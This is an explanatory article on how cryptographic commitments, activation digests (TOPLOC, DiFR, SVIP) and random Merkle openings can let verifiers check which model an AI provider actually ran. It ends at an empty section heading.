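# Can cryptographic commitments prove facts about an AI inference without disclosing the model?

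## Commitments, proofs and what an AI provider might want to prove

A cryptographic commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data, so that its owner can later reveal the data or prove something about it, but cannot change it. Companies that sell access to large language models could use commitments to back up claims about their service. For example, a company could publish a commitment to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and later prove that a particular answer came from those weights. Here, the provider is the party that runs the model and makes the claim, and the verifier is anyone who checks it, such as a customer, auditor or regulator. Most of the technical work on this idea dates from 2025 and 2026.

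### What a customer cannot see

Customers who pay for a model's answers through an API, the interface by which programs send requests to a provider, don't see how those answers are produced. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes a provider could make to save money. It could run a smaller or older model when demand is high, or store the weights with fewer bits per number (quantisation). It could also skip layers, drop the early part of a long conversation, shorten the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede the customer's question), or return a cached answer to a similar request. Some of these changes have innocent motives. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that reroutes requests to a less busy variant of the model under heavy load.

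According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic sees four uses for proofs of this kind. An outside evaluator could confirm that the model under test is the one on sale. An operator could detect a compromised server. A researcher could show that a safety analysis used a given model, and a regulator could enforce a rule that providers serve only approved models.

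### What audits of the output have found

The simplest check is to send the model questions and study the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the weights, then counts the positions where two answers have the same word or word fragment. If two answers from one source agree more often than two answers from different sources, the sources differ. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of flagging a changed model) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024 the researchers ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released.

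Cai and colleagues then tried to defeat such audits. When the provider sent only a fifth of requests to a quantised copy, the equality test did no better than chance. They also trained text classifiers to tell a model from its quantised copy, but these were right close to 50% of the time, whereas earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Comparing exact text also failed, because the APIs' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched a local run of the same model, even with randomness switched off. The probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text gave a stronger signal, but many providers withhold them.

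Auditing methods have improved since. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask an endpoint to pick a letter, number or colour, because models' choices are stable and distinctive. With 250 requests, which cost under five cents, they told 16 current models apart. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests the harder case where a provider swaps the model on one request in ten. Using 200 requests, its method detected the swap with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test had no power in the settings where the paper compares the two methods. API-TAIL still almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model served from its developer's own platform with default settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that output text can reveal quantisation,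 though this depends on the question and the model.

These tools have found real discrepancies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such resellers. Of 24 endpoints examined closely, 11 failed a fingerprint test. One Google model answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tested 28 reseller endpoints with obscure factual questions, including some that the real model always gets wrong in the same way, and flagged 7 of them.

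Still, an audit of this kind has limits that better statistics will not remove. It needs a trustworthy reference, either the weights or an official endpoint, and neither is available when the suspect is the only company that sells the model. It tests an endpoint over hundreds of requests and cannot establish which model produced the single answer a customer cares about. A provider that recognises the test questions can send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one, and Fang and colleagues state that their method gives no cryptographic security in that case. A mismatch also has many possible causes. Miao and colleagues found that adding an instruction about the style or format of answers made their test reject a DeepSeek endpoint nearly every time, although the model was unchanged. A pass does not prove that the model is genuine either. In a trial with known swaps, Zhang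 and colleagues found that the equality test missed 18.67% of them.

A provider that wants to be believed must therefore supply its own evidence about the computation that produced the answer.

### How a language model produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. In some models, called mixtures of experts, the feed-forward step has many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them for each token, so most of the weights are not used for that token.

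The intermediate numbers are called activations. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, write the basic step as

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in G_j} w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation to compute, $G_j$ is the set of earlier activations that feed into it, $w_{ij}$ are the weights on those connections, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. Attention has a more complicated formula, but each number still follows from earlier numbers by a known rule. The trace is the full list of activations from one inference. Anyone who has the relevant weights and a small piece of the trace can check that piece without recomputing the rest.

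The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula with one adjustable setting, the temperature $T$, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k/T}}$$

If there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. The provider's software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding unlikely candidates. A number called the seed determines the random draws. Greedy decoding instead always takes the token with the highest score.

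The hardware processes all the tokens of a prompt together in one pass, known as prefill, because they are all known at the start. The model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token is part of the input for the next. Once the answer exists, a verifier who holds the weights can feed in the prompt and answer together and recover the model's scores at every position in one pass, so checking an answer is quicker than generating it.

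Chips compute in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of operations affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Two honest runs of the same model on different chips, or alongside different customers' requests, therefore produce slightly different activations and occasionally a different token. This is probably one reason Cai and colleagues never saw an exact match.

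### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change to the data gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A provider can commit to a file of weights by publishing its hash. The commitment is binding, which means the provider cannot later produce a different file that matches the hash. A commitment may also need to be hiding, which means it reveals nothing about the data, even to someone who guesses it. A plain hash does not hide data that has few possible values. An activation stored in 8 bits has only 256 possible values, so a verifier can hash them all and see which one matches. To prevent this, the provider hashes the value together with a random string, called a salt, and keeps the salt secret until it opens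 the commitment.

A trace can have billions of entries, and a Merkle tree lets a provider open just a few of them. The provider hashes each entry with its salt to get a leaf, then hashes the leaves together in pairs. It repeats the pairing with the results until one value remains, the root, which commits the provider to every entry.

In a toy version, the hash of two numbers, $H(a,b)$, is the remainder when $17a + 31b + 5$ is divided by 101. The provider wants to commit to four activations, 12, 7, 40 and 3, and draws the salts 58, 21, 90 and 66.

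- The leaves are $H(12,58) = 88$, $H(7,21) = 68$, $H(40,90) = 41$ and $H(3,66) = 82$.
- The next level has two values, $H(88,68) = 74$ and $H(41,82) = 12$.
- The root is $H(74,12) = 19$. The provider publishes 19 and nothing else.

Later a verifier asks for the third activation. The provider sends the value 40, its salt 90, the neighbouring leaf 82 and the value 74 from the other half of the tree, and keeps the other three activations private. The verifier computes $H(40,90) = 41$, then $H(41,82) = 12$, then $H(74,12) = 19$, and the root matches. If the provider had claimed 39 with the same salt, the verifier would have arrived at 49 and rejected the claim.

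The choice of hash function matters. With the toy hash, a provider who wants to pass off 39 as the third activation can solve a small equation to find the salt 71, and the false value opens correctly because $H(39,71)$ is also 41. Nobody can do this with a real hash function, and binding depends entirely on that.

Openings stay short as the tree grows, since each doubling of the entries adds one hash. With a billion entries, an opening contains about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. Song also hashes each entry's address into its leaf, which stops a provider from presenting a genuine activation from one layer as one from another.

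A digital signature, by contrast, lets anyone check that a particular signer approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key for checking the signature. The signature does not show that the message is true, so a provider can run a small model and sign a statement that it ran the large one.

### Proofs, soundness and random challenges

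Merkle trees are good at opening single entries, but to check a relation among billions of entries at once, cryptographers usually use polynomials. For example, the polynomial $x^2 + x + 3$ takes the values 3, 5 and 9 at $x = 0$, $1$ and $2$, so its coefficients carry the same information as those values. This polynomial encoding alone neither hides the values nor binds anyone to them. A polynomial commitment binds the provider to the polynomial, and the provider can then prove its value at any point the verifier names without sending the whole polynomial.

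One point is enough because two different polynomials through $n$ values agree at fewer than $n$ points. Proof systems work with remainders after division by a large prime, often near $2^{64}$. If the provider has tampered with a list of a million values, the probability that a random point misses the difference is about $2^{-44}$. A proof system can combine such checks to reduce a claim about an entire inference to claims about a few random points.

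Any proof system guarantees completeness, which means that an honest provider passes, and soundness, which means that a verifier accepts a false statement only with a stated small probability. A zero-knowledge proof also guarantees that the verifier learns nothing about the secret data except that the statement is true.

A proof of inference can be sound without keeping the model secret. *Sable* (2026) describes such a proof for models with public weights, which is not zero-knowledge, and estimates that using this type of proof on a closed model would reveal its weights after about 20,000 uses. Zero knowledge also protects only the provider's information. *NanoZK* (2026) states that its system hides weights and activations from the verifier but lets the provider read the customer's prompt. Most full proof systems handle only whole numbers, so they prove inference by an integer version of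 the model, rewritten for the purpose, rather than by the floating-point model that serves customers (native inference).

Many checks depend on a random challenge. After the provider commits, the verifier picks the entries to open or the point to evaluate. A provider that knew the choice beforehand could do the honest work only there. Waiting for a challenge is awkward when a service answers millions of requests and the verifier may not check an answer until a year later. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's choice with a hash. The provider hashes its commitment together with the request and the answer, then derives the challenge from the result. Any change to the committed data changes the hash and therefore the challenge, so the provider cannot aim for a particular one.

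But the provider can try again with a new salt, which produces a new challenge. A cheat that gets past one challenge in a million will succeed after about a million attempts, which a computer can make quickly, so designers have to account for repeated attempts. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts by a provider over the life of the service and still requires the chance of a bad response getting through to stay below $2^{-40}$.

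### The facts a provider might prove

The statement "This answer came from that model" contains several claims, and proving one does not prove the others. A provider can run the right weights with the wrong system prompt, or someone can edit the output of a correct computation before it is delivered. Every check also relies on something the verifier already has, which Anchuri and colleagues call the ground truth. Both sides must agree on which function the provider claims to have computed before anyone can verify the claim.

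| Fact | What the provider fixes | What the verifier must already hold |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights | A model commitment, published before the request | An authentic copy of that commitment, and a reason to connect it with the advertised model |
| Which prompt | The customer's request and a commitment to any hidden instructions | The request, and the commitment to the hidden instructions that should apply |
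| Which precision | The number formats and the permitted rounding error | The published formats and error limits |
| Which sampling rule | The temperature and cut-offs, and a seed chosen in advance | The rule, and a commitment to the seed or a share in choosing it |
| That the output is unaltered | A signature on, or a proof about, the exact text | The text as received, and the provider's public key or the model commitment |
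| When it was made | A reply that includes the verifier's random number, and a dated record | That random number, and a date from someone other than the provider |

Precision needs its own row because a commitment to stored weights does not prove how the provider computes with them at run time. A provider can load the committed weights and still compute attention in a lower-precision number format.

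If the provider can choose the seed after seeing the results, it can generate fifty answers, keep the one it likes and truthfully prove that the model produced it. Committing to the seed beforehand prevents most of this selection, and including a random contribution from the customer prevents more.

A provider might want to prove when it made a reply. A fresh random number from the verifier, called a nonce, shows that the provider made the reply after receiving the number and did not reuse a stored reply. To prove that it made the reply by a certain date, the provider has to place a commitment somewhere it cannot backdate, such as a log that an outsider keeps.

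Even with every row covered, a proof about computation shows only that the provider has a trace that fits the committed model and leads to the answer, according to Song. It does not establish which machine did the work or when, and a provider could compute the trace after the fact. Song thinks this does not hinder the detection of cost-cutting, since producing a valid trace late costs at least as much as running the model honestly.

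### Four views of how to do it

Researchers disagree about how much of the computation to check and how much to ask of the verifier. Their proposals fall into four groups.

- Activation digests: the provider keeps a short summary of selected activations, as in the TOPLOC scheme, and somebody with the weights later recomputes them and compares.
- Random openings: the provider commits to the whole trace in a Merkle tree and opens a few randomly chosen parts, which Anchuri and colleagues can do in milliseconds where full proofs take minutes.
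- Full zero-knowledge proofs: the provider proves every step, and with a system such as Anthropic's FlashProve, as Infobae reports, a verifier needs only the model commitment, the question and the answer.
- Signed records: the provider signs a statement of facts about each request and uses selective disclosure to show some fields while the others stay hidden but fixed, in some designs with an attestation, which is a signed report from secure hardware about the software it is running.

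## The case for short activation digests that someone recomputes later

Activation digests defer nearly all the work of verification to the rare occasions when somebody checks an answer. The provider stores only a few bytes with each answer, and nobody reruns the model unless a customer or auditor doubts the result.

The argument for this arrangement is mainly economic, since most answers will never be questioned and proving every one would waste money. A provider that cuts costs with a cheaper model has to use it on many requests, so a random sample will include some of them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, add that spot checks are affordable because models generate text for a few dollars per million tokens. They contrast this with zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024 that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

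Activations are also better evidence than text, because two models can write similar sentences while computing quite different numbers. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on 90,000 prompts to distinguish Llama 2 13B's writing from that of six smaller models. The classifier rejected 36.1% of the genuine answers and accepted 58.9% of the substitutes.

### How TOPLOC makes a digest

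The best-known scheme, TOPLOC, comes from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on computers contributed by strangers and so needs to know whether they did the work. TOPLOC uses the last hidden state, the list of numbers that the final layer produces for each token and from which the model computes its logits. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B this list has 4,096 entries. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, make one digest for every 32 new tokens:

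1. The provider lays the 32 hidden states end to end, which gives 131,072 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, and picks out the 128 largest.
2. It looks for a modulus, a number that leaves a different remainder for each of the 128 positions. The remainders fit in two bytes, and many of the positions do not.
3. It treats each remainder as an $x$ and the 16 bits of the activation found there as a $y$. It then interpolates, which means finding the polynomial that passes through all 128 points, using remainders after division by a prime.
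4. It stores the modulus and the polynomial's 128 coefficients.

A toy version keeps three values instead of 128 and does arithmetic with remainders after division by 17. Suppose the largest activations are at positions 5, 22 and 40, and their values, written as whole numbers, are 9, 14 and 3. The provider first tries 17 as the modulus for the positions, but 5 and 22 both leave a remainder of 5. With 16, the remainders are 5, 6 and 8, which are all different.

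The polynomial must now pass through (5, 9), (6, 14) and (8, 3). The provider can build it one point at a time. It starts with 9, adds $5(x-5)$ to get 14 at $x = 6$, and adds a multiple of $(x-5)(x-6)$, which leaves those two points alone, to get the third point right:

$$9 + 5(x-5) + 5(x-5)(x-6) \equiv 5x^2 + x + 15 \pmod{17}$$

At $x = 8$ this gives 343, which leaves the required remainder of 3 when divided by 17. The digest consists of the modulus 16 and the coefficients 15, 1 and 5. It omits the positions because the verifier will find them again by rerunning the model.

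In the full scheme, the modulus and each of the 128 coefficients take two bytes, so a digest takes $2 + 128 \times 2 = 258$ bytes. Storing the hidden states themselves would take $32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144$ bytes (the 262 KB that Ong and colleagues give), about 1,000 times as much. A plain list of the 128 values and their positions would take 528 bytes, since each position takes 17 bits. For a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, the digests would take about 8 gigabytes and the raw hidden states about 8 terabytes.

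### Why large activations survive rounding

An ordinary hash of the activations would be useless because honest runs rarely match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different answers. A digest therefore has to record something that rounding differences rarely change.

Each activation in a hidden state is a sum of many terms. Its rounding error depends mostly on the size of those terms, much less on the size of the total. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the total is small but the error does not shrink with it, so small activations have larger relative errors than large ones.

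An error of a given size affects small activations more than large ones. Models commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The exponent gives the power of two at or below the number, and the mantissa places the number on one of 128 steps between that power and the next. An activation of 24 lies between 16 and 32, where each step is 0.125, so an error of 0.03 moves it by about a quarter of a step. Adding the same error to an activation of 0.02 more than doubles it and changes its exponent.

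### How a verifier checks the digest

The verifier feeds the prompt and the answer through the model in a single pass. For each block of 32 tokens, it finds the 128 largest activations in its own hidden states, divides their positions by the stored modulus, and evaluates the polynomial at the remainders. For each position that the provider also selected, the polynomial returns the provider's activation.

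In the toy version, an honest verifier finds large activations at positions 5, 22 and 40, evaluates the polynomial at 5, 6 and 8, and recovers 9, 14 and 3. Its own activations might be 9, 14 and 4, which is close enough. A verifier whose model has a large activation at position 3 instead gets $P(3) = 12$, which is unrelated to anything the provider computed.

TOPLOC counts how many of the 128 exponents disagree and rejects the digest if the count passes a threshold of 38. Where the exponents agree, it checks the mean and median differences between the mantissas against separate limits. The documentation for Prime Intellect's code library, *TOPLOC*, demonstrates the comparison with digests of four values. After every activation was increased by 1%, all the exponents still matched and the mantissas differed by one to two steps on average.

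### What the tests found

Ong and colleagues tested three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Prime Intellect's own INTELLECT-1. They generated answers with one setup and checked them with another. The setups differed in the type of chip (Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip or its RTX 4090 gaming card), the number of chips sharing the work, and the implementation of attention (FlashAttention 2, FlexAttention or PyTorch's built-in version).

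At most 28 of the 128 exponents disagreed in honest runs, below the threshold of 38. When the researchers changed the prompt, at least 95, 74 or 67 disagreed, depending on the test. An unrelated set of activations should disagree on almost every exponent, since a random 16-bit number has about one chance in 256 of having the right one. The counts for changed prompts are probably lower because some positions in a model's hidden state hold large values whatever the text.

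The paper reports 100% accuracy in detecting changes of model, prompt and precision, although the margin for 8-bit precision was narrow. The researchers chose their thresholds from the same error statistics they used to calculate accuracy, so the perfect score shows that thresholds can separate the cases in their data but doesn't measure how well those thresholds work on new models and chips.

Making the digest took 0.26 milliseconds per token for Llama 2 13B. A provider that generates 50 tokens a second for a customer spends 20 milliseconds on each token, so the digest would add about 1.3% to generation time.

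### An encoding, not a cryptographic commitment

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe TOPLOC's digests as cryptographic commitments to the hidden states. The digests are polynomial encodings, which TOPLOC uses to save space. They are not polynomial commitments, nor are they cryptographic commitments in the strict sense.

In the toy digest, for example, the polynomial $5x^2 + x + 15$ also takes the values 15, 4 and 3 at $x = 0$, 1 and 2. A provider could therefore present the same four stored numbers as the digest of activations 15, 4 and 3 at positions 0, 17 and 2, and nobody could prove otherwise from the digest alone.

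A polynomial commitment prevents the switch. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a standard construction in which the provider publishes a single value, $g^{f(\tau)}$. Here $f$ is the polynomial, $g$ is a public element of a mathematical group, and $\tau$ is a number that nobody knows. The provider would have to break the cryptography to get two different values accepted for $f$ at the same point.

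This matters less for TOPLOC than it might seem, because a TOPLOC verifier never asks the provider to open anything. It recomputes the activations and needs the digest only as a record of what the provider reported at the time. The provider can't change that record later if it sends the digest with the answer or publishes an ordinary hash of the digest. A verifier without the weights can't use the digest, but a real commitment would let the provider prove individual values to that verifier.

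### TOPLOC in use

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC to check the work of outside contributors when it trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. The company trained it by reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding its better answers. The contributors generated these answers on their own chips and earned rewards for them. Without this check, a contributor who ran a smaller model would have earned the same rewards for less work and spoiled the training data.

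Jaghouar and colleagues report that making digests slowed generation by about 1%. A validator that the company trusted reran the answers, though the design lets it check a random sample instead of all of them. Contributors could not tell which answers it would check, and they lost rewards if one failed. Digests alone were not enough, so the validator also checked how the tokens were chosen. For example, contributors could save money by ending an answer early, so the validator required the end-of-text token to have a probability above 0.1.

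A larger run followed in the summer of 2025. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) announced a second version of TOPLOC for models too large for one machine, in which each contributor runs a few layers and passes the activations on. The validator checks the end result and, if it is wrong, goes back through the stages to find the first contributor at fault. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 chips took part and produced four million samples, and the system wrongly penalised contributors 37 times, or about nine times per million samples. That is much better evidence on false alarms than the original experiments, though the company doesn't explain how it established that those 37 penalties were wrong. It also doesn't show how many cheats went undetected.

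Estimates of the compute needed for checking vary a lot. Jaghouar and colleagues write that a check can be up to 100 times faster than the original generation. In the SYNTHETIC-2 run, checking took about 25 times less compute than generation, while Karvonen and colleagues estimate that processing known text in one pass is usually three to five times more efficient. The saving probably depends on how busy the provider's chips are, because a server that generates answers for many customers at once already uses its hardware efficiently.

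### DiFR: smaller fingerprints and a check on the tokens

Karvonen and colleagues proposed two methods. Activation-DiFR is a direct rival to TOPLOC. Instead of the largest values, it saves a random projection of the hidden state $a$. The provider and the verifier derive the same random matrix $P$ from a shared number, and the provider stores $Pa$, which might have eight entries where $a$ has 4,096. The verifier computes its own hidden state $\hat a$ and measures the distance

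$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert$$

Random projections roughly preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so $d$ is small when the full hidden states are close. The provider can save more space by recording only some tokens.

TOPLOC's original digest and Activation-DiFR both show that a text and its activations fit together, but not that the model chose the text. Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' other method, does check the choice, and needs no digest. It relies on a common way of drawing tokens called the Gumbel-max trick. The software uses the seed to generate a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution for each token in the vocabulary, then picks the token with the highest $\ell_i + T g_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the logit and $T$ the temperature. Each token is then picked with exactly its correct probability at that temperature. A verifier with the seed can regenerate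 the same random numbers, so it doesn't have to treat the choice as random.

Suppose the verifier computes logits of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog" at temperature 1, and the seed gives random numbers of −0.3 and 0.9. Adding these to the logits gives 1.7 and 1.9, so the next word should be "dog". The token scores 0 if the provider's answer has "dog" and 0.2, the gap between the totals, if it has "cat". Rounding might explain a gap of 0.2, but a gap of 3 would be much harder to explain. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

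The researchers tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, with about a million tokens per setup. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty setup scores worse than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A stricter version counts only thresholds that raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of honest batches. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three:

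| Method | Fault | Tokens checked | AUC | AUC with under 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-DiFR | Weights in 4 bits | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| Activation-DiFR | Attention cache in 8 bits | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Activation-DiFR | Wrong seed | 16 | 0.867 | 0.506 |
| Token-DiFR | Weights in 4 bits | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| Token-DiFR | Attention cache in 8 bits | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
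| Token-DiFR | Wrong seed | 100 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |
| Token-DiFR | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

(The attention cache holds results for earlier tokens, so that the model doesn't compute them again.)

The paper's headline claim, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights, uses the more lenient of two measures. On the stricter one, Activation-DiFR still needs only four tokens for a perfect score, up from two. Token-DiFR needs far more text because a degraded model usually produces the same token as the real one, and those tokens provide no direct evidence. It missed the small temperature change on the stricter measure, although it caught the change when the provider and verifier used the same chips and software.

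Activation-DiFR was also more compact than TOPLOC. To detect an 8-bit attention cache in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.999 on the stricter measure, it needed 0.31 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 0.63. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on one type of chip and the verifier on another, the figures rose to 7.25 and 32 bytes.

Any method that compares a rerun with the original may mistake an honest difference in software for cheating. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest run with different software, from Hugging Face, had an average Token-DiFR score of 0.06, while the version with 4-bit weights scored 0.05. Karvonen and colleagues treated the Hugging Face runs as too different to count as honest noise and left them out of their main results. That is reasonable, but it means the two sides must agree on which software is acceptable before a mismatch can count as evidence of cheating.

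Token-DiFR already works on public services that offer open models, because greedy decoding needs no seed. In November 2025 the researchers sent 2,000 prompts to five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A high divergence score is therefore a reason to question the provider, but it doesn't by itself prove that the model is worse.

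### SVIP: a check without a rerun

Sun and colleagues designed SVIP so that customers could check answers without running the large model. A platform that connects customers with independent providers of open models first trains two small networks on hidden states from the genuine model. One compresses the hidden states for a prompt into a vector of about 4 KB, and the other uses this vector to predict a fact about the prompt, such as which words it contains. Because the networks were trained only on the genuine model's hidden states, the prediction should fail on those of another model.

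For each request, the provider returns the answer and the compressed vector. The customer runs the small prediction network and compares its output with the true fact. This check takes less than 0.01 seconds.

A provider can easily fool this simple version by working out the right prediction from the prompt and searching for a vector that produces it, without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. SVIP therefore gives the customer a secret that changes the expected prediction, so the provider no longer knows which prediction to match. The researchers estimate that the platform has to renew the training after 80 to 120 million requests.

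With five models of 13 to 70 billion weights, SVIP wrongly flagged an honest provider on 3.49% of requests on average. When a provider substituted one of six smaller models, SVIP accepted the result on fewer than 3% of requests. Those rates are too high to settle a dispute about one answer, but they fall quickly when requests are combined. If both are below 5%, combining 30 independent requests brings them below one in 100,000. The protection is still statistical and depends on how well a trained network resists attack. SVIP also checks only how the provider processed the prompt, so it does not establish what produced the answer.

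### Who can do the recomputing

A digest adds little overhead only because someone else can rerun the model to check it. That party needs access to the weights, the answer and the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions, for as long as a dispute could arise. Checking the sampling also requires the provider's sampling code and, unless the provider used greedy decoding, the seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers let customers set the seed for each request and that they agree on a standard sampling method.

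None of this is a serious obstacle for open models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, and a customer who lacks the hardware can ask someone else to do the check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *VeriLLM* that TOPLOC relies on one trusted party to do the rerun. They propose drawing verifiers at random from a network of independent operators, most of whom must be honest, and letting either side appeal once to a new group. They estimate that checking takes about 1% of the computation of the original inference. This spreads trust across more parties, but every verifier still needs the weights. With SVIP, the customer doesn't need them, but only because the platform used the genuine model to train the check.

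Customers of a closed model cannot rerun it, and Karvonen and colleagues state that their methods don't let outsiders verify such a service. The company that owns the model could still use the methods to check its own servers for faults or tampering, or to check a cloud host that runs the model under licence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses Token-DiFR to look for a compromised server that smuggles out the weights by hiding them in its choice of tokens.

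To convince anyone else, the company has to give the weights to a re-runner that both sides trust, such as an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement or a regulator with a secure copy. The re-runner would also see the customer's prompt, and it needs assurance that its copy is the advertised model. The customer cannot check whether the digest matched and has to trust the re-runner's report.

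## The case for committing to the whole computation and opening random parts

Random openings let the verifier check an inference without rerunning it. The provider puts every activation from the inference into a Merkle tree and sends the root with the answer. The verifier then picks a few places in the computation at random, the provider opens the activations and weights used there, and the verifier checks only that arithmetic.

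Committing to the whole computation adds little work because hashing is fast. Anchuri and colleagues write that full proof systems typically add an overhead of 1,000 times or more, since they perform heavy cryptography for every elementary step. Opening random parts takes much less computation but gives less certainty about any single answer, which they consider acceptable for catching a provider that cheats routinely. If each check catches a substitute model only one time in ten, the probability that 50 checks all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Penalties can also deter cheating. If cheating saves one cent per answer and the provider gets caught on 1% of answers, any penalty above one dollar makes cheating unprofitable.

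### The random-path protocol

Anchuri and colleagues' protocol treats the model as a network of neurons. Each neuron computes one activation from the activations of its parents, the neurons that feed into it. Everyone knows which neurons are connected, but only the provider knows the weights and activations.

1. After training, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights. The protocol assumes that this commitment is correct.
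2. For each request, the provider runs the model, records the trace, and sends the answer with a Merkle root over the trace.
3. Only then does the verifier reply with a random number.
4. The random number determines a path through the network. The path starts at an output neuron, moves to one of that neuron's parents, and continues one layer at a time to the input.
5. For every neuron on the path, the provider opens its activation, the activations of all its parents, and the weights on the connections between them.
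6. The verifier checks the openings against the two commitments and recomputes each neuron on the path from its parents. It accepts the answer only if every neuron matches.

### A small network

Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and seven neurons in three layers. F and G stand for two possible answers, and the larger value wins. (The non-linear function $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes no difference here because every value is positive.)

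The provider has committed to the rules in the second column but serves a fine-tuned version in which two weights have changed. In that version, D is $2A + 2B - C$ and E is $A - B$.

| Neuron | Committed rule | Value in the committed model | Value in the substitute | Committed rule applied to the substitute's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1 + x_2$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | $2x_1 - 3x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
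| C | $-x_1 + 4x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | $A + 2B - C$ | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| E | $A - B + C$ | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| F | $2D - E$ | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| G | $D + E$ | 7 | 8 | 8 |

An honest provider would answer G. Suppose the verifier's random number selects the path G, E, B. The provider opens G = 7 and its parents, D = 3 and E = 4, and the verifier confirms that $3 + 4 = 7$. The provider then opens A, B and C, and the verifier confirms that $3 - 1 + 2 = 4$. B depends only on the inputs, which the verifier already knows, so the verifier can confirm that $4 - 3 = 1$. All three neurons match, so the verifier accepts.

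The substitute outputs F instead. Suppose the provider commits to the substitute's trace and the path is F, D, A. F passes because $12 - 2 = 10$. At D, the committed weights give $3 + 2 - 2 = 3$, but the provider committed to 6, so the verifier rejects the answer.

### Why one random neuron is not enough

A simpler test would check one neuron chosen at random from the whole network. In the example, only D and E break the committed rules, so this test would miss the substitution five times out of seven. Checking a path always catches it, because every path goes through D or E.

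Real networks have the same problem. Anchuri and colleagues found that discrepancies typically appear only in late layers, so a random check in an early layer will probably pass even if the answer is wrong. A path includes one neuron from every layer. It also runs from the answer the customer received back to the prompt the customer sent, neither of which the provider can change.

If the input is correct and every neuron follows the committed rule, the output must be correct. If the output is wrong despite a correct input, at least one neuron breaks the rule, and the verifier's chance of finding one depends on how many neurons do. An ordinary substitute model breaks the rule at many neurons, but if a provider forged a trace with a single bad neuron, most paths the verifier could open would miss it.

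### What the protocol guarantees

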